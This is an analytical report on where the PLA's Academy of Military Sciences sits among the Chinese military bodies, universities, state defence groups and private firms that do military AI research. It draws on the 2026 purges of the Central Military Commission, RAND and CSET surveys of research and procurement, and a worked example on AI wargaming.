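The purges have affected the CMC, to which the academy reports. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a CMC vice-chairman, and Liu Zhenli, chief of its Joint Staff Department. Their formal removal on 28 August left two active members on a commission that once had seven, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). The two are Xi and Zhang Shengmin, whose career has been in discipline inspection. The Party expelled Zhang Youxia and Liu in September, according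 to Xinhua's *张又侠、刘振立严重违纪违法被开除党籍军籍* (2026). In October a meeting of its Central Committee listed 34 disciplinary cases, 16 of them military, according to Radio Free Asia's *五中全会公布处分大批军工领导* (2026).

The academy's formal reporting line seems to have survived, but the purges have removed many of the people likely to use its work. Wuthnow writes in CSIS's *Assessing Xi’s Unprecedented Purges of China’s Military* that the CMC no longer functions as an effective decision-making body. The Joint Staff Department, which plans operations, has lost its chief and four deputies. Acting or unconfirmed officers appear to fill many other senior posts, according to CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026). But Lin and colleagues found that the bureaucracy continues to pass down orders, so the academy probably still receives research tasks.

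The academy might even gain influence, since Xi has fewer experienced officers to consult. One of its competitors, the CMC Science and Technology Commission, is also in trouble. Two of the commission's former heads have lost their places in China's elite academies, according to Caixin's *Ex-Directors of China’s Military Tech Commission Lose Elite Academic Titles* (2026).

But access to Xi is less useful if advisers are afraid to disagree with him. Thomas Christensen of Columbia University argues in the CSIS collection that if generals were removed because they doubted the PLA's readiness, their successors will have a strong incentive to report only good news. The same incentive could distort advice on AI, because a warning like Sun's would be harder to send Xi now that he has called for wider use of the technology.

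## How is AI research divided across the Chinese military and its suppliers?

The academy officially leads Chinese military science, but many other bodies also do AI research. The CMC Science and Technology Commission funds early-stage research, and the CMC Equipment Development Department develops and buys weapons. The military universities and the services have their own researchers, while state defence firms, civilian universities and private companies compete for contracts. Their formal roles are fairly distinct, but much of their research overlaps, and there is little public evidence that the academy coordinates it.

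### The academy and the CMC's own organs

Kania writes that the academy is officially designated to lead the PLA's whole scientific enterprise. Air University's *Artificial Intelligence Technology and China's Defense System* similarly describes its task as driving defence innovation. It is unclear what this role involves in practice. A lead body might set priorities, distribute money or prevent duplicate research, but in the PLA a CMC steering committee sets the priorities for military research, and the Science and Technology Commission has its own plans, expert groups and fund for cutting-edge technology.

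Like the Equipment Development Department, the commission grew out of the old armaments department. Broadly, the commission looks for new technology with military potential, while the department turns technology into equipment. The commission has funded research at Tsinghua University on how people and machines work together, and has a "rapid response small group" that helps the PLA use commercial technology. The academy's scientists also take part in the commission's work, including Zhou Jin of the medical institute, who has contributed to an expert group on psychological warfare and cognitive technology. Kania's account dates from around 2020, so some of these programmes may have ended.

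The Taiwanese defence analyst 王 (2025), in *中共促進 AI 軍事應用之軍民融合策略初探*, describes how the Equipment Development Department looks for civilian inventions through a scheme called Huiyan (慧眼行动, roughly "discerning eye"). About every six months, the department invites proposals from universities, private companies and the institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the country's main civilian research organisation. Under a 2021 notice, technology that still needs development can receive up to 2 million yuan (about $280,000), and technology that could enter equipment within one to three years can receive up to 10 million yuan. The first category is close to the commission's own work, so a university with a promising algorithm could plausibly approach either the department or the commission.

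### The military universities and the services

The Washington think tank Brookings (2020) named the academy, the National Defense University and NUDT as authoritative institutions whose thinkers expect AI weapons to matter greatly in future wars. The National Defense University mainly educates senior officers and writes about command and strategy, while NUDT trains engineers and does much more technical research.

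NUDT is also the military body that does the work most similar to that of the Systems Engineering Research Institute. It has a College of Systems Engineering, and its AI researchers work on connecting many machines. In January 2026, state television reported that NUDT researchers were testing software that lets one operator control more than 200 drones, which can divide tasks among themselves.

The PLA dissolved the Strategic Support Force in April 2024. Its space and cyber units became the Aerospace Force and the Cyberspace Force, and a new Information Support Force took charge of the PLA's networks. In June 2025 the College of Information and Communication left NUDT to become the Information Support Force's engineering university, and rose one grade. It teaches big data and "intelligent vision", among other subjects. Organisation charts from before 2024 therefore place some of the PLA's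 work on networks and data under the wrong body.

The best recent survey of what military researchers publish is *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), from the US research organisation RAND. It covers more than 100 articles from January 2024 to July 2025. The team drew on 16 journals and on news and commentary in outlets such as PLA Daily. Military universities publish some of the journals, and others are AI or defence industry titles in which PLA researchers often publish. The team started with a few journals and added more as it found relevant work. It also reviewed all the journal publications of staff at NUDT's College of Intelligence Science.

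According to the survey, most of the research aims to build AI into "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to striking it. For example, one program might pick out a ship in a radar image, a second predict its course and a third choose which missile to fire. These programs have to exchange data quickly and in a common format, so many of the articles deal with combining data from land, sea, air and space, coordinating groups of drones, and keeping communications open under jamming. This work is largely systems engineering, though the survey does not mention the Systems Engineering Research Institute.

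The services mostly study problems related to their own equipment and tasks. Researchers at the Air Force Engineering University applied for a patent in 2022 on predicting what an approaching aircraft intends to do. The Army Research Institute has a framework for assessing how vulnerable different AI systems are. Staff at the logistics force's engineering university have written about humanoid robots that could carry supplies and repair equipment, but they concede the robots' power supply and algorithms are not yet good enough.

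The RAND team found reports of units using AI in warehouses, but only conceptual discussion of using it to speed up combat decisions or coordinate drones. The NUDT test is a partial exception because it used real drones, but it was a demonstration for state television, and enemy jamming of the operator's signals would make the task much harder.

The survey mentions the academy only once, as the affiliation of authors who wrote about unmanned forces in PLA Daily in April 2025. It attributes the same article to an army brigade elsewhere, so the link is uncertain. Wang and colleagues did not count articles by institution, and their journal list includes titles from NUDT and the air force and navy engineering universities but not the academy's China Military Science. The single mention is therefore a poor measure of how much the academy publishes on AI.

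### State firms, universities and private companies

China's large state defence groups have set up their own AI institutes. 王 lists seven, all founded between 2021 and July 2022. The parent groups make weapons, vehicles, missiles, spacecraft, electronics, ships and aircraft, and the institutes mostly work on AI for these products. Five of the seven also list unmanned systems or platforms among their main subjects.

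Contract records give a better idea of who supplies the PLA. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), collected 2,857 public notices of AI-related contract awards from January 2023 to December 2024 for *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*. They identified the notices using keywords and a language model, and a person decided where the two disagreed. Eleven of the 15 organisations with the most contracts were state firms or defence-linked research institutions. China Electronics Technology Group had the most contracts of any state firm, with 90.

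In all, 1,560 organisations won at least one contract. The study looked more closely at the 338 that won two or more:

| Type of supplier | Number | Contracts | Total value | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State firms | 40 | About 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Firms reporting no state ownership | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

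The number of contracts won by state firms is estimated from the contracts' total and average values, allowing for notices that gave no price. On these figures, a typical state firm won about ten contracts, a research institution about eight and a private firm about three. By this count, private firms won the most contracts as a group, but few of them ranked near the top of the list. The voice technology company iFlytek Digital was the only private firm to win 20 or more.

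The data don't include secret contracts, and established defence firms probably win a larger share of those. The study also counts hardware that "may incorporate" AI, so some of the contracts could be for fairly ordinary drones.

The Academy of Military Sciences is not among the top 15 suppliers. Eleven of those 15 are state firms or defence-linked institutions, a group that would have included any institute of the academy. They are seven state firms, three universities and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. One of the universities is the Beijing Institute of Technology, which led the work on ChatBIT. Further down the list, 51 of the 55 research institutions are universities and one is the Chinese Academy of Sciences, so at most three could be institutes of the military academy. Its institutes could also be among the roughly 1,200 organisations that won a single contract. It would not be surprising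 if they won few contracts or none, since a military institute can receive tasks and money from its superiors without bidding for them.

The academy is much more likely to appear as a buyer, but McFaul and colleagues do not break down the purchases by military unit, so their figures are not enough to confirm this.

A second CSET study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), draws on more than 9,000 public requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024, in which the PLA described what it wanted to buy. It focuses on command, intelligence, communications and targeting. The PLA asked for software to recognise submarines from sonar, track satellites, make and detect deepfakes, and control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Many requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was trying out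 ideas rather than equipping whole units. The study has the same gap as the first, since it omits the names of the issuing units because the documents are sensitive.

Some of the requests closely resemble the academy's own projects. One was for a system to tabulate the time, place and circumstances of events and predict how they would develop. The War Institute's patent application from June 2024 covers a similar step, turning news into structured data. Other requests were for translating English documents and automatically producing weekly and monthly reports, similar to what the academy's information centre was building. The academy may have issued these requests itself, or other units may have wanted the same tools without knowing about its work.

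### An example: computer wargaming

Wargaming is a useful application to follow because it needs both theorists, who decide how each side would fight, and engineers, who build the software.

China's central government called for military simulation in its 2017 national AI plan, which listed it as one of three main military uses of AI, along with command decisions and defence equipment. By early 2018 the War Institute's laboratory had new computer models of joint campaigns, though there is no evidence that these used AI.

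The RAND survey cites two 2025 papers on AI methods for wargames, both in the journal Acta Automatica Sinica. One uses a graph neural network to predict how a game will develop. The network represents each unit as a point and links related units, such as a battery and the radar that guides it. It repeatedly updates the data for each point using data from linked points, so the loss of the radar also changes the prediction for the battery. The method is meant to let users see the reasons for a prediction. The other paper uses a large language model to choose moves. The survey does not connect either paper with the academy.

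The Chinese Institute of Command and Control, a national society, runs a yearly wargaming contest to find talented teams. An air force research unit chairs the society's board, and private companies also have seats on it. One of these companies, Huashu Defence Technology (华戍防务), sells a joint-operations wargame called Mozi and a platform for building AI players for it. 王 argues that the society's meetings give companies early knowledge of what the military needs, which helps them win contracts.

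Magicode, a Beijing-based supplier, won three AI-related contracts in 2023 and 2024. It advertises that several branches of the PLA use its AI-enabled simulations for training and wargaming. McFaul and colleagues do not report what the contracts were for or which units signed them. Another supplier, Huaru Technology (华如科技), makes simulations of joint operations, but in 2024 the PLA banned it from bidding for three years for breaking procurement rules.

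Each step has at least one known participant, but no public document shows that the War Institute's models influenced the two papers, or that either paper led to a product the PLA bought. The nearest thing to a link is the customer list of Yuanting Technology (渊亭科技), an AI company in Xiamen. The list includes the academy, NUDT, the Science and Technology Commission and the Equipment Development Department. Yuanting sells software for training several AI agents together, which would suit a wargame. The list does not specify what the academy bought, and it still includes the Strategic Support Force, so some of the purchases must date from 2024 or earlier.

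### Planned division or duplication?

These arrangements could be a planned division of labour. The CMC has separate organs for early research and for equipment, and the services mostly study their own problems. A single body, the new Information Support Force, is responsible for networks that every service uses. The seven state groups founded their AI institutes within about 18 months of one another, and each institute focuses on its own group's industry. The timing suggests a common instruction or incentive, although rivals copying one another could produce the same pattern.

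There is also good evidence of duplication. Kania describes research on brain-machine interfaces, which let people control machines with brain signals, at three separate military bodies: NUDT, the Information Engineering University and the academy's medical institute. NUDT's team had worked on them for more than 20 years. Even more organizations say they work on the design of large systems, which is the Systems Engineering Research Institute's own field. At least four of the seven industry institutes list it among their subjects, often using the same words (体系 and 总体) that appear in the names of the academy's simulation laboratory.

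Some of this duplication may be deliberate. A short trial contract costs little, so the PLA can set several teams the same problem and keep the best answer. Competition also seems real in the public part of the market, where state firms, research institutions and private companies each won just over 60 per cent of their recorded bids. But the notices list only the three best bids for each contract, so the true success rates are lower.

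Duplication does more harm when the results have to work together. If the navy and the air force buy wargames that store missile ranges and damage in different ways, neither can easily use the other's game to rehearse a joint campaign. Someone then has to set common standards or pay to translate between the two. A body that leads military science would be an obvious choice for this job, and systems engineers would be well suited to it.

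The evidence best fits a planned division of money and authority, with much looser control over the research itself. Most of the evidence for the academy's leading role is a formal designation from around 2020. There is no publicly known case of the academy merging two competing projects or making the services adopt a common standard for their AI systems, either of which would be stronger evidence.
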